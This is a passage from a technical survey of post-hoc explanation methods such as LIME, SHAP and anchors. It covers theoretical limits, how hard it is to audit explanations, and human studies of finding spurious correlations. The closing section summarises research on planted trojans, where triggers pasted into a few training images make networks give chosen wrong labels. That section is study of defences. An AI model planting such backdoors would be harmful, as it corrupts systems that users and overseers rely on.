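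So LIME's rankings are far from arbitrary on these models. But the tests delete words, which is also how LIME and SHAP calculate their weights. Success at predicting the effects of deletions is weak evidence that the weights can predict the effects of substituting a different word or slightly increasing a number.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports weaker results in a different setting. The researchers compared SHAP's scores for features inside a language model with the effects of altering those features directly. Most of the associations disappeared after statistical correction. SHAP detected added sentiment well above chance but failed to locate deletions. Agreement between attribution methods did not predict agreement with the measured effects, so Molnar's coherent picture is weaker support than it seems.

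How often real models resemble the crop pair probably depends on the question. If an output rises steadily with a feature, the sign of the feature's effect near one input matches the overall trend, and SHAP will often indicate the correct direction for inputs far from the average. Neither is a reliable guide when the best value of a feature is in the middle of its range, as it is for many medical measurements.

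### No explainer suits every neighbourhood

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) gives a reason why success in one kind of test does not carry over to another. It shows that eight methods, including LIME, SHAP's regression and Integrated Gradients, all fit a simple model to the black box around one input, but differ in which altered inputs they use and how they measure error.

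Let $G$ be the family of simple models that an explainer can use, and let $\ell(f,g,x)$ be the error of a simple model $g$ at the point $x$. The smallest worst-case error that any member of the family can achieve is

$$d(f,G)=\min_{g\in G}\,\max_x\,\ell(f,g,x)$$

Han and colleagues proved that however accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f,G)$. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem. For example, take $f(x)=x^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. The best single straight line is the constant ½, whose largest error is ½, so $d(f,G)$ is ½ and every linear explanation is off by at least that much somewhere. The tangent at zero is nearly perfect close to zero but is off by 1 at both ends.

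The proof is short because it requires only one bad point and a neighbourhood around it. That neighbourhood may not interest anyone. In practice, it makes no sense to ask for the best explanation until the user specifies which changes to the input matter.

An explanation can be right everywhere, however, when $d(f,G)$ is zero, meaning that the model is as simple as the explainer. Han and colleagues tested this with a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. Methods that add small amounts of noise recovered the regression's coefficients. Versions of LIME and SHAP that set features to zero recovered each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value.

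Using a neural network trained on the same data, Han and colleagues altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed. LIME and SHAP did best when the alteration set features to zero, and methods based on slopes did best when it added noise. Han and colleagues also use a separate name, C-LIME, for a version of LIME that adds normally distributed noise. Bilodeau and colleagues tested something close to C-LIME, so results for "LIME" in the two studies describe different procedures.

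### Weights of zero, and weights on unrelated features

A weight of zero does not prove that the model ignores the feature. XOR shows this for one input. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) proved in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that a model can depend on a feature even if the feature's SHAP value is zero for every input that occurs in the data.

For example, a lender has three equally common kinds of record: home loans in the North, home loans in the South and car loans in the East. Its model also scores combinations of loan type and region that never occur.

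| Record | Occurs in the data | Model's score | SHAP value of region |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, home loan | yes | −1 | 0 |
| South, home loan | yes | +1 | 0 |
| East, car loan | yes | 0 | 0 |
| North, car loan | no | +5 | +3 |
| South, car loan | no | −5 | −3 |
| East, home loan | no | 0 | 0 |

For a home loan in the North, SHAP averages the effect of adding the region in two cases. When the loan type is included first, adding the region moves the score from 0 to −1. When the loan type is not included, the average also covers Northern car loans, which score +5, and adding the region moves it from 0 to +1. These two changes cancel, so SHAP gives region no credit and assigns the whole score to loan type. Loan type therefore gets −1 in the North and +1 in the South, although it is the same in both places.

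Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a fix, which is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating SHAP values, so that every combination appears. In the example, this raises the average size of the region's SHAP value from 0 to 0.67. They proved that if a feature's SHAP value is zero on all these combinations, the model ignores the feature there, and that if the average size is small, dropping the feature does limited harm. The guarantee also covers KernelSHAP, the usual approximate method, however poor the approximation is. It depends on artificial records, which reveal the hidden dependence here but are a weakness when the aim is to describe the model's behaviour on realistic inputs.

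The opposite mistake is to conclude from a nonzero weight that a feature is associated with the thing predicted. Suppose a skin sensor measures a patient's temperature plus an error caused by the warmth of the room, and a second sensor measures that error. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second reading is not associated with the patient's temperature, but its weight is −1, and removing it would make the model worse.

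Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give suppressors nonzero importance. The weight describes the model correctly, but a doctor would be wrong to infer from it that patients in warm rooms tend to have lower fevers.

### What the user must already know about the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, a study they revised in November 2026, extend the negative results to more methods. They start from what the user already knows, expressed as a class $\mathcal F$ of models that might be in use. Seeing the prediction at an input $x_0$ narrows this class, and seeing the explanation $\mathcal E$ may narrow it further:

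$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}:\mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}$$

An explanation is informative if, for a random sample of other inputs of some finite size, it can rule out a pattern of outputs that was still possible after the prediction. Otherwise, it is uninformative.

An explanation that gives only a model's slope at one point can be uninformative. The function $x+0.001\sin(5000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, but its slope swings between −4 and 6. If the user cannot rule out such wiggles, the slope at the input could be −4 even though the output rises over any visible distance.

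| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the input | all differentiable functions | functions with limited slopes that change at a limited rate |
| SHAP values | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision strictly between 0 and 100% | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with 100% precision | | trees of any depth |
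| Some input with a different decision | trees of any depth, continuous functions | trees of limited depth |
| The nearest input with a different decision | | trees of any depth, continuous functions |

Anchors normally need only 95% precision, and the remaining 5% of cases can lie anywhere inside the rule's region, so these anchors are uninformative for deep trees. SHAP reports each term's contribution exactly for additive models built from deep trees, but it is still uninformative because a term's output at one feature value does not restrict its output at others. This answers Molnar's defence better than the crop example does. The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that anchors do not overlap.

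Günther and colleagues mention LIME only as a variant of slope-based methods and prove no separate theorem for it, but a similar argument works for LIME on a table of continuous measurements. LIME's weights depend on the model only through its outputs on the altered copies, of which there are 5,000 by default. A rich enough class of models contains another model that matches the original on all those copies and has any outputs we choose on a given set of other records.

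"Uninformative" means that the user cannot exclude anything with certainty. Someone who has good reason to think that smooth models are more common than wiggly ones may still learn something from a slope, but Günther and colleagues leave that kind of reasoning to future work. Conversely, an explanation can count as "informative" and still be of little practical use. For SHAP on trees of limited depth $K$, the proof relies on samples that use up all $2^K$ possible leaves. At a depth of 20, that is over a million records, so a user with a few hundred may learn nothing.

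An explanation should come with a fact about the model's simplicity. Suppose the slope at the input is 2, and an engineer can guarantee that the slope changes by no more than 10 for each unit of the feature. The slope then stays positive for at least 0.2 units in each direction, so the user can conclude that increasing the feature by 0.1 will raise the output. Without the guarantee, the user could not draw a firm conclusion about that increase from the slope.

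### Asking the model directly

Once users have stated their question precisely, they can often answer it by running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this instead of attribution and calculate how many runs it takes. Suppose all quantities range from 0 to 1, and an engineer wants to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. Suppose also that the output never changes by more than the feature does (a smoothness bound of 1).

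If the output differs by 0.01 at some point in the range, it must differ at least slightly at every point less than 0.01 away. Those points form a stretch 0.02 long in a range of 0.05, so a random query falls in it with probability 0.4. Five queries, a thousandth of the number LIME uses by default, all miss with probability $0.6^5$, or 8%, which gives a sensitivity of about 92%. A model that ignores the feature never shows a difference, so there are no false alarms.

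For $k$ features that change together, a bound $L$, a largest feature change $\delta$, an output change $\varepsilon$ and $n$ queries, the same reasoning gives

$$\text{sensitivity}\ge 1-\left(1-\left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{k}\right)^{n}$$

With ten features, about one random query in 10,000 succeeds. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 queries, but the formula gives 88% for 20,000 and reaches 90% at about 22,000. Testing the ten features one at a time would take only 50 queries, but it would miss effects that appear only when two features change at once, like those of the OR model.

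These figures assume that the change in output does not occur at the edge of the range. If it does, only half of the stretch lies inside the range, and five queries detect the change 67% of the time. For ten features at the far corner, detecting it 90% of the time would take about 22 million queries. For one feature, three evenly spaced queries, at increases of about 0.017, 0.033 and 0.05, are certain to detect the change, because every point where it could occur is less than 0.01 from at least one of them.

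The smoothness bound is the harder requirement to meet, because engineers seldom know it for a large network. If the true bound were 10 rather than 1, five random queries would detect a narrow spike in the output only 18% of the time, and detecting it 90% of the time would take 57 queries. A decision tree has no such bound, since its output can jump between neighbouring inputs. Queries still show exactly what the tree returns at the points tested.

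## Auditing a whole model from explanations at single points

Someone deciding whether to deploy a model can collect explanations for many inputs, or let SP-LIME choose a varied set, and try to judge the whole model from them. That judgement can only be as good as the explanations, which the reader may have no way to compare with the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) derives how much data an outsider would need to check them. The amount is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the data that each explanation covers, which can be tiny for models with many features.

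### What the auditor sees

In their example, a company uses a model to screen job applications. The company wants its hiring to look fair, so applicants have some reason to doubt the explanations it gives them. A regulator, or a group of applicants who pool the letters they received, wants to check.

A local explanation in this framework consists of a region $R_x$ around the input $x$ and a simple classifier $g_x$ meant to match the model $f$ inside that region. For example, the company might tell an applicant that the model rejects people with no degree and less than two years' experience. The region is then all such people, and the simple classifier rejects everyone in it. Anchors have exactly this form. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat LIME and methods based on slopes as giving a linear classifier in a ball around the input. LIME's kernel fades gradually, with no edge, so a company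 using LIME would have to state a region before anyone could audit its explanations this way.

The local loss of an explanation is the share of its region on which the simple classifier and the model disagree. Its local mass is the share of all realistic inputs that fall inside the region:

$$L(E,f,x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\,\big|\,x'\in R_x\bigr],\qquad \Lambda(E,f,x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl[x'\in R_x\bigr]$$

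Here $E$ is the explanation method and $\mu$ is the distribution of realistic inputs. If 3% of applicants have no degree and less than two years' experience, and the model accepts 10% of them, the explanation has a local mass of 0.03 and a local loss of 0.1.

A low local loss is easy to achieve in a tiny region. If the region contains only the applicant, the loss is zero, but the explanation just repeats the decision. At the other extreme, if a simple classifier matched the model on every input, the company could use it instead.

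To judge a whole set of explanations, the auditor chooses a threshold $\gamma$ and asks how many explanations have a local loss at or above it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call this share the explainability loss:

$$L_\gamma(E,f)=\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\bigl[L(E,f,x)\ge\gamma\bigr]$$

They use a threshold because an average could not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

The auditor receives a random sample of applications, with the model's decision and the company's explanation for each, and estimates the explainability loss from these. She cannot choose the applications, submit invented ones or look inside the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider this the most realistic arrangement, because companies try to disclose as little as possible.

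### Why small regions need so much data

To check one applicant's explanation, the auditor has to see what the model decided for other applicants in the same region. About 240 of them are enough to estimate an error rate of 10% to within 5 percentage points, with 99% confidence. If the region holds 28.6% of all applicants, the highest average coverage in Ribeiro and colleagues' tests of anchors, the auditor would need a random sample of about 840 to find 240 in the region. The sample would have to be about 22,000 if the region holds 1.1%, the lowest average coverage in those tests, and 240 million if it holds one applicant in a million.

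An auditor with too few records in any one region might still hope to learn something by pooling weak evidence from all of them. Suppose the regions are a million separate boxes of equal mass, every explanation states that the model accepts everyone in the box, and the threshold is 30%. One model rejects 20% of the applicants in every box, so every explanation passes. Another rejects nobody in half of the boxes and 40% in the other half, so half of the explanations fail. If no box contains more than one sampled applicant, the auditor sees the same thing in both cases: one rejection in five, scattered at random. (Some applicants would receive an explanation that contradicts their own decision. The definition allows this, but a real applicant would notice.)

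An auditor can tell the two models apart by looking at pairs of applicants in the same box. The first model rejects both members of a pair 4% of the time, and the second 8%. A sample of 100,000 contains about 5,000 such pairs, so the auditor would see roughly 200 double rejections from the first model and 400 from the second, even though nine boxes in ten are empty. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ruled out this method by constructing models that also match on pairs, triples and larger groups.

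Their lower bound allows the auditor some error. Explanations with a local loss within a fraction $\epsilon_1$ of the threshold can count either way, and the final estimate can be off by $\epsilon_2$. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest local mass of any explanation. For every auditing method and almost any distribution of the data, there are a model and a set of box-shaped explanations for which the method fails at least a third of the time if the sample size $n$ satisfies

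$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\max(\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2)\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\max(\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2)}}$$

Here $c_0$ and $c_1$ are fixed constants. With small tolerances the exponent of $\lambda$ is close to 1, so the required sample grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. The theorem assumes tolerances below 1/48, a threshold below 1/3 and a local mass smaller than $\epsilon_2^2$.

A second theorem gives an amount of data that is always enough. The auditor splits the sample in two, takes the explanations from the first part, and tests each one on the records from the second part that fall in its region. This works with a sample of size

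$$\tilde O\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\epsilon_1^2}\right)$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. This bound also grows as $1/\lambda$, so the local mass really is what makes an audit easy or hard.

Neither bound is much use for planning a real audit. With the constants in the proof, a local mass of one in a million and tolerances of 0.01, the lower bound guarantees failure only for samples of up to about 13,000. It is also a worst-case result, showing only that some model and explanations make the audit fail. The upper bound is just as conservative. For regions that each hold 10% of the data, a threshold of 10%, tolerances of 0.1 and 95% confidence, its formula requires about 11 million records.

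The amount of data an audit needs depends on how much the regions overlap as well as on their size. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate the average label in a region around each input, which for an anchor amounts to estimating its precision. In their analysis, the difficulty depends on the largest number of inputs one can pick so that none lies in another's region. If the regions overlap so heavily that this number is ten, at most 2% of inputs can have regions that hold a thousandth of the data or less. A few tiny regions therefore need not spoil an audit, although a bound based on the smallest region might suggest that they would. Many small, separate regions do require a lot of data, and Bressan and colleagues present this as further support for the negative result.

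*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) describes an earlier approach that doesn't use regions. It checks whether inputs that receive the same explanation also receive the same prediction. The required sample grows with the number of different explanations the explanation method can return, and with too many, an auditor cannot verify faithfulness. Two inputs would almost never get exactly the same LIME weights, so an auditor would have to round the weights or keep only the names of the top features.

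### Three spheres

How small the regions have to be depends on the model and on the kind of explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three spheres with the same centre, one just inside the other, in a space with $d$ dimensions. Each sphere holds a third of the data. The model answers "yes" on the inner and outer spheres and "no" on the middle one. They proved that for any point on the outer sphere, an explanation made of a ball and a linear classifier has

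$$L(E,f,x)\ge\tfrac16\qquad\text{or}\qquad\Lambda(E,f,x)\le 3^{\,1-d}$$

So the explanation is either wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers almost none of the data. In the second case, it covers at most 1/81 of the data in five dimensions, about 1/20,000 in ten, and less than a billionth in 20.

A linear classifier fails on a larger ball because its boundary is flat and the spheres are curved. A straight line running outwards from the centre crosses the three spheres at almost the same place, and the model's outputs at the crossings are yes, no and yes. The flat boundary passes between those crossings on only a few such lines. On all the others, the classifier gives the same output at all three crossings and gets at least one of them wrong.

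A smaller ball contains less curvature, but in many dimensions it also excludes nearly all the data. The part of a sphere within 22 degrees of a given point, measured from the centre, makes up 3.6% of the surface in three dimensions and less than a billionth in 20.

With a local mass that small, a random sample of a million records would have less than one chance in a thousand of containing any record from a given region. Collecting 240 records from that region would take a sample of about 280 billion. This calculation is only illustrative, because it combines results about different kinds of explanation. The lower bound on data applies to boxes in which the simple classifier gives one constant answer, while the spheres example uses balls with linear classifiers.

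The example is also contrived. In 20 dimensions, the outer sphere's radius is less than a millionth larger than the middle sphere's, and the inner sphere's is less than two trillionths smaller. Any measurement error would make them indistinguishable. The model's answer depends only on the distance from the centre, so an explanation that could use this distance as a feature would need only two cut-off points to be right everywhere.

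Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe that real explanations of images have the same problem, because a linear classifier that explains one photograph would hardly work on any other natural photograph. This is plausible, but they did not measure the local mass of such explanations. They accept that anchors can be useful and auditable for tables with few columns. Günther and colleagues conjecture more generally that a model can have useful local explanations for all inputs only if it is already simple.

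Small regions also limit what accurate explanations could show about the whole model. A thousand perfect explanations, each covering a billionth of the inputs the model will face, would together cover at most a millionth of them.

### What a passed audit leaves open

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that passing the audit is necessary but not sufficient for trust. An explanation can match the model throughout its region and still mislead. For example, Zhong and colleagues' loan explanation with the irrelevant age condition has a local loss of zero.

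Accurate explanations can also describe a bad model. If a hiring model rejected everyone over 50 and the company's letters gave this as the reason, the explainability loss would be zero because the letters were accurate. The auditor would still have to decide whether the rule was acceptable.

SHAP falls outside the framework because it gives neither a region nor a simple classifier that an auditor could compare with the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore do not prove that SHAP values are hard to audit, and they leave the question of how to audit them to future work.

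### When provider and recipient want different things

The need to audit explanations depends on who provides them. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, such as a company building a skin cancer detection system for doctors, both sides want the system to work, so the company has good reason to choose the most helpful explanations. A bank and a rejected loan applicant are in an adversarial setting, because the applicant may want to use the explanation to contest the decision and the bank would prefer one that gives her no grounds to do so.

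The bank can choose among many explanations because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. It can use any of several respectable methods, each with its own settings, and some methods also require it to choose a reference dataset. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in the German credit data, which are statements such as "you would have received the loan if your income had been 10,000 euros higher". The bank could truthfully give whichever explanation was hardest to challenge.

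The bank can also influence explanations through its choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. On breast cancer data, Bordt and colleagues found that the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. These comparisons are individual cases and do not measure how often the problem occurs. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *ExpProof* that providers can also make a biased model's explanations look innocuous.

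Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind are unsuitable for adversarial settings but still useful for debugging and scientific research. To check whether the bank's explanations have any connection to its model, an examiner must be able to query the model. They argue that an examiner with this access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups on a dataset she chooses.

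### What more access would change

Some evidence suggests that honest explanations can save an auditor work. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who chooses her own queries and wants to know whether a particular feature, such as sex, can change a model's decision. The simplest method is to submit random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the decision changes for at least 1% of such pairs, testing 299 of them gives her at least a 95% chance of finding one where it changes.

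An auditor needs only one truthful counterfactual to tell whether a linear classifier uses sex. The counterfactual is the nearest input with a different decision, and it differs from the original in exactly the features with nonzero weights, so the auditor checks whether sex is among them. For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used the path of tests leading to each decision as the explanation. The table gives the average number of queries for trees of depth 15.

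| Data | Nodes in the tree | Queries with explanations | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover type | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

Explanations can therefore still help an auditor who can query the model, but they reduce the number of queries she needs only if she can trust them. Checking the stated precision of a single anchor to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,000 samples by the standard bound that Yadav and colleagues use. If the company might be lying about its explanations, random testing takes fewer queries, which supports Bordt and colleagues' advice in the adversarial case.

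If the auditor's queries go through the company, it could answer all of them with a different model from the one it uses on real applicants, and the auditor would have no way to tell. *XAudit* suggests handing the model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries instead.

The ExpProof system offers a cryptographic alternative. The company first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it ran LIME correctly on the committed model, without disclosing anything more about the weights. In tests on networks with two layers of 16 units, Yadav and colleagues needed at most about 1.5 minutes to generate a proof and 0.12 seconds to check it, using 300 altered copies per explanation, far fewer than LIME's default. The proof would stop a company from swapping models, but it cannot show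 that the model is fair or the explanation informative.

Choosing her own queries would also help the auditor with small regions. She could place 240 queries directly inside a region, however little of the data it holds, and the factor of $1/\lambda$ would disappear. But the local loss is measured on realistic inputs, and a region with a billionth of the data may contain no real records. She would have to invent some, and her estimate would depend on how well they resembled real ones.

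An auditor who knows the model completely still needs data. Bressan and colleagues proved that estimating regional averages can be impossible even for a learner who knows the model exactly. For example, an auditor might know that a model rejects everyone with less than two years' experience. To work out what share of applicants in a region it rejects, she would still need to know how many of them have less than two years' experience. Auditors therefore benefit from access to the training data, or another representative dataset, as well as to the model.

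Researchers disagree about how much access an audit requires. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the ability to query the model as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries alone are not enough.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also favour greater access. They conclude that groups of users who have only their own decisions and explanations can never audit the explanations of complex models, and that an audit requires a third party with access to the model's parameters or even its training data. Companies may find this easier to accept because they would not have to publish the model. With the source code and training data, the auditor could check that the company had used its explanation method properly, retrain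 the model with other settings and run her own tests. Bordt and colleagues point out that she still could not determine which of several reasonable explanations was correct.

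## Whether explanations help people find faults

An engineer who works on a model can use explanations more simply than an outside auditor can, by reading a few dozen and looking for something that should not be there. Held-out accuracy can miss such faults when the test data share the training data's misleading patterns, as with the newsgroup posts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes such shared patterns as common. The best evidence that LIME reveals faults that accuracy misses comes from Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 experiments with people.

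### Two newsgroup classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity to see how well classifiers trained on newsgroup posts worked on text from elsewhere. They tested the classifier that relied on "Posting" and "Host", and another trained after they had removed many such words by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
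|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would pick the original, which did little better than a coin toss on the web pages.

People on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then compared the two classifiers. They knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each saw six-word explanations from both classifiers side by side for six posts, and picked the classifier they thought would work better in the real world. Most picked the cleaned classifier, and they did best when SP-LIME had selected the posts.

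Most people also chose correctly with explanations from the simpler method that removes influential words one at a time. LIME did better, but part of the benefit came from seeing any list of influential words. No group saw the posts without explanations, but Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study whose participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on these data and still missed the problem.

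In a second experiment, ten participants read LIME explanations of the original classifier and marked words it should not use. The researchers deleted each person's words, retrained the classifier, and gave each new version to five more people. After a third round, they had 250 classifiers. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the participants did not know those pages existed. Each classifier took about 11 minutes of human work. This experiment provides stronger evidence than the first because it measured performance on new data rather than people's opinions of a model.

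Ribeiro and colleagues tested a similar choice between models with simulated users. They added ten artificial features that helped predict the class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then made pairs of random forests whose validation accuracies were almost equal but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. Over 800 runs, LIME explanations of examples picked by SP-LIME helped simulated users pick the better forest more often than any alternative tested. But the simulated users recognised every artificial feature they were shown, which is often the hard part for real users.

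### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier for the best-known demonstration of LIME. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. The classifier had wrongly classified a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, first without explanations and then with them.

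| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the fault was easy to find. Snow is visible, easy to name, and obviously irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf. Both mistakes among the ten pictures pointed to snow, and nearly half of the students had named it before they saw any explanation. The students also saw the same pictures twice, with no control group, so a second look may account for some of the change.

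*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares training people with and without explanations, using methods other than LIME. After training, participants predicted the outputs of a biased image classifier. Three kinds of heatmap, which colour the image regions that mattered most, helped significantly. One of these, Occlusion, covers part of the image at a time and is the closest of the three to LIME. Saliency, which uses the slope of the network's output at each pixel, was among the least helpful methods on this task but the most helpful on a different one.

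### Faults the user does not expect

An engineer usually does not know in advance what fault to look for. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. The paper tests whether explanations would help her discover this.

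They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knees and recognise dog breeds. In each task they added a signal to the training images of one class: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then measured how much each network relied on the signal:

$$\text{spurious score}=\Pr\bigl[\hat y(x^{+})=j\;\big|\;\hat y(x)\ne j\bigr]$$

Here $j$ is the class that had the signal in training, $\hat y(x)$ is the network's prediction for an image $x$ without the signal, and $x^{+}$ is the same image with the signal added. The score is the share of images whose prediction switches to class $j$ when the signal is added. A network counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85 and as sound if its scores for all three signals and all classes were below 0.1.

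Adebayo and colleagues used a measure of visual similarity to compare heatmaps. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity, and above 0.75 high similarity. The table gives the range of scores across four methods for the bone-age task.

| Comparison | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's heatmap and the true location of the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
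| Faulty and sound networks' heatmaps, images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Faulty and sound networks' heatmaps, images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

If an engineer suspected the tag and generated an explanation for an image containing it, the explanation would probably highlight the tag. The same check would fail for the blur, even if she suspected it.

The second row concerns an engineer who has only ordinary images. High similarity means that a faulty network's explanations look normal. For the tag, three of the four methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39, so the heatmaps did differ. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that they would not reveal the fault. The similarity scores alone do not establish this, but an engineer with one network has no fault-free version to compare it with, and the altered heatmaps may not look wrong on their own.

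Explanations also raised false alarms about sound networks. On dog photographs with a tag, the slope heatmaps of sound networks matched the tag's location with a similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag, so someone looking for the tag would have suspected both. *Feature salience* (2026), which used watermarks and image lightness, likewise concludes that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task.

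Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| What participants saw | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
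|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad averages a network's slopes over noisy copies of the image. Among people who had no warning, its heatmaps lowered the faulty classifier's median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Only people who had both a warning and scores for named concepts, one of which was the spurious signal, rejected the classifier.

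LIME was not one of the four heatmap methods. It might raise fewer false alarms about a tag, because greying out a tag that a sound network ignores should hardly change the output. It would probably do no better with a blurred background, because greying out a background patch removes both the blur and the scenery, so a high weight would not show which mattered.

Sometimes the cause of an error is not in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to their training photographs. It often labelled sheep without the patch as cows. A heatmap of such an error cannot highlight the patch, because the image does not contain it. To discover the cause, an engineer would have to examine the training data or find a sheep photograph with the patch.

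### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that explanations contain more information about unknown faults than these results suggest. They replaced the human reader with a second classifier that looks at an explanation and guesses whether the model behind it is faulty. In bits, the lowest average loss such a classifier can reach is

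$$\ell_{\min}=1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\text{faulty}},P_{\text{sound}})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if faulty and sound models produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the two never overlap. Classifiers rarely get close to this limit in practice, so Cardozo and colleagues report the share of correct guesses, for which chance is 50%.

For each of three planted signals (a square, a stripe and noise), they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models and kept 30 of each for testing. With heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, the second classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on a dataset of simple flat shapes and at least 98.7% of the time on a dataset of three-dimensional shapes. On the three-dimensional shapes, it did almost as well with images that lacked the signal and belonged to unaffected classes, where a person would see nothing unusual.

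Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the earlier similarity scores. In a test with artificial heatmaps, pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the true location of the signal, while a perfect explanation scored 1. Their own score is easier to interpret because noise scores near 50%.

But their classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models with the same planted signal as the test models. An engineer who could build 70 models with the fault would already know what it was. The result shows that faults leave traces in explanations, and that someone might one day build a tool to detect those traces, but it does not help people who read heatmaps today.

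### Planted triggers and an edge detector

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, included LIME in a test with planted trojans, which are hidden rules that make a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears. They pasted a small picture onto one in every 3,000 training images and changed the labels. The network then classified images with a smiley face as "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time, and wallets with a green star as "orangutan" 98.0% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary test set would have revealed little of the problem.

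For each of two networks, researchers ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images with triggers and measured how well each heatmap correlated with the trigger's location. For comparison, they used an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using any information about the network. Only Occlusion consistently did better than the edge detector. Five other methods, including LIME, did modestly better on average.

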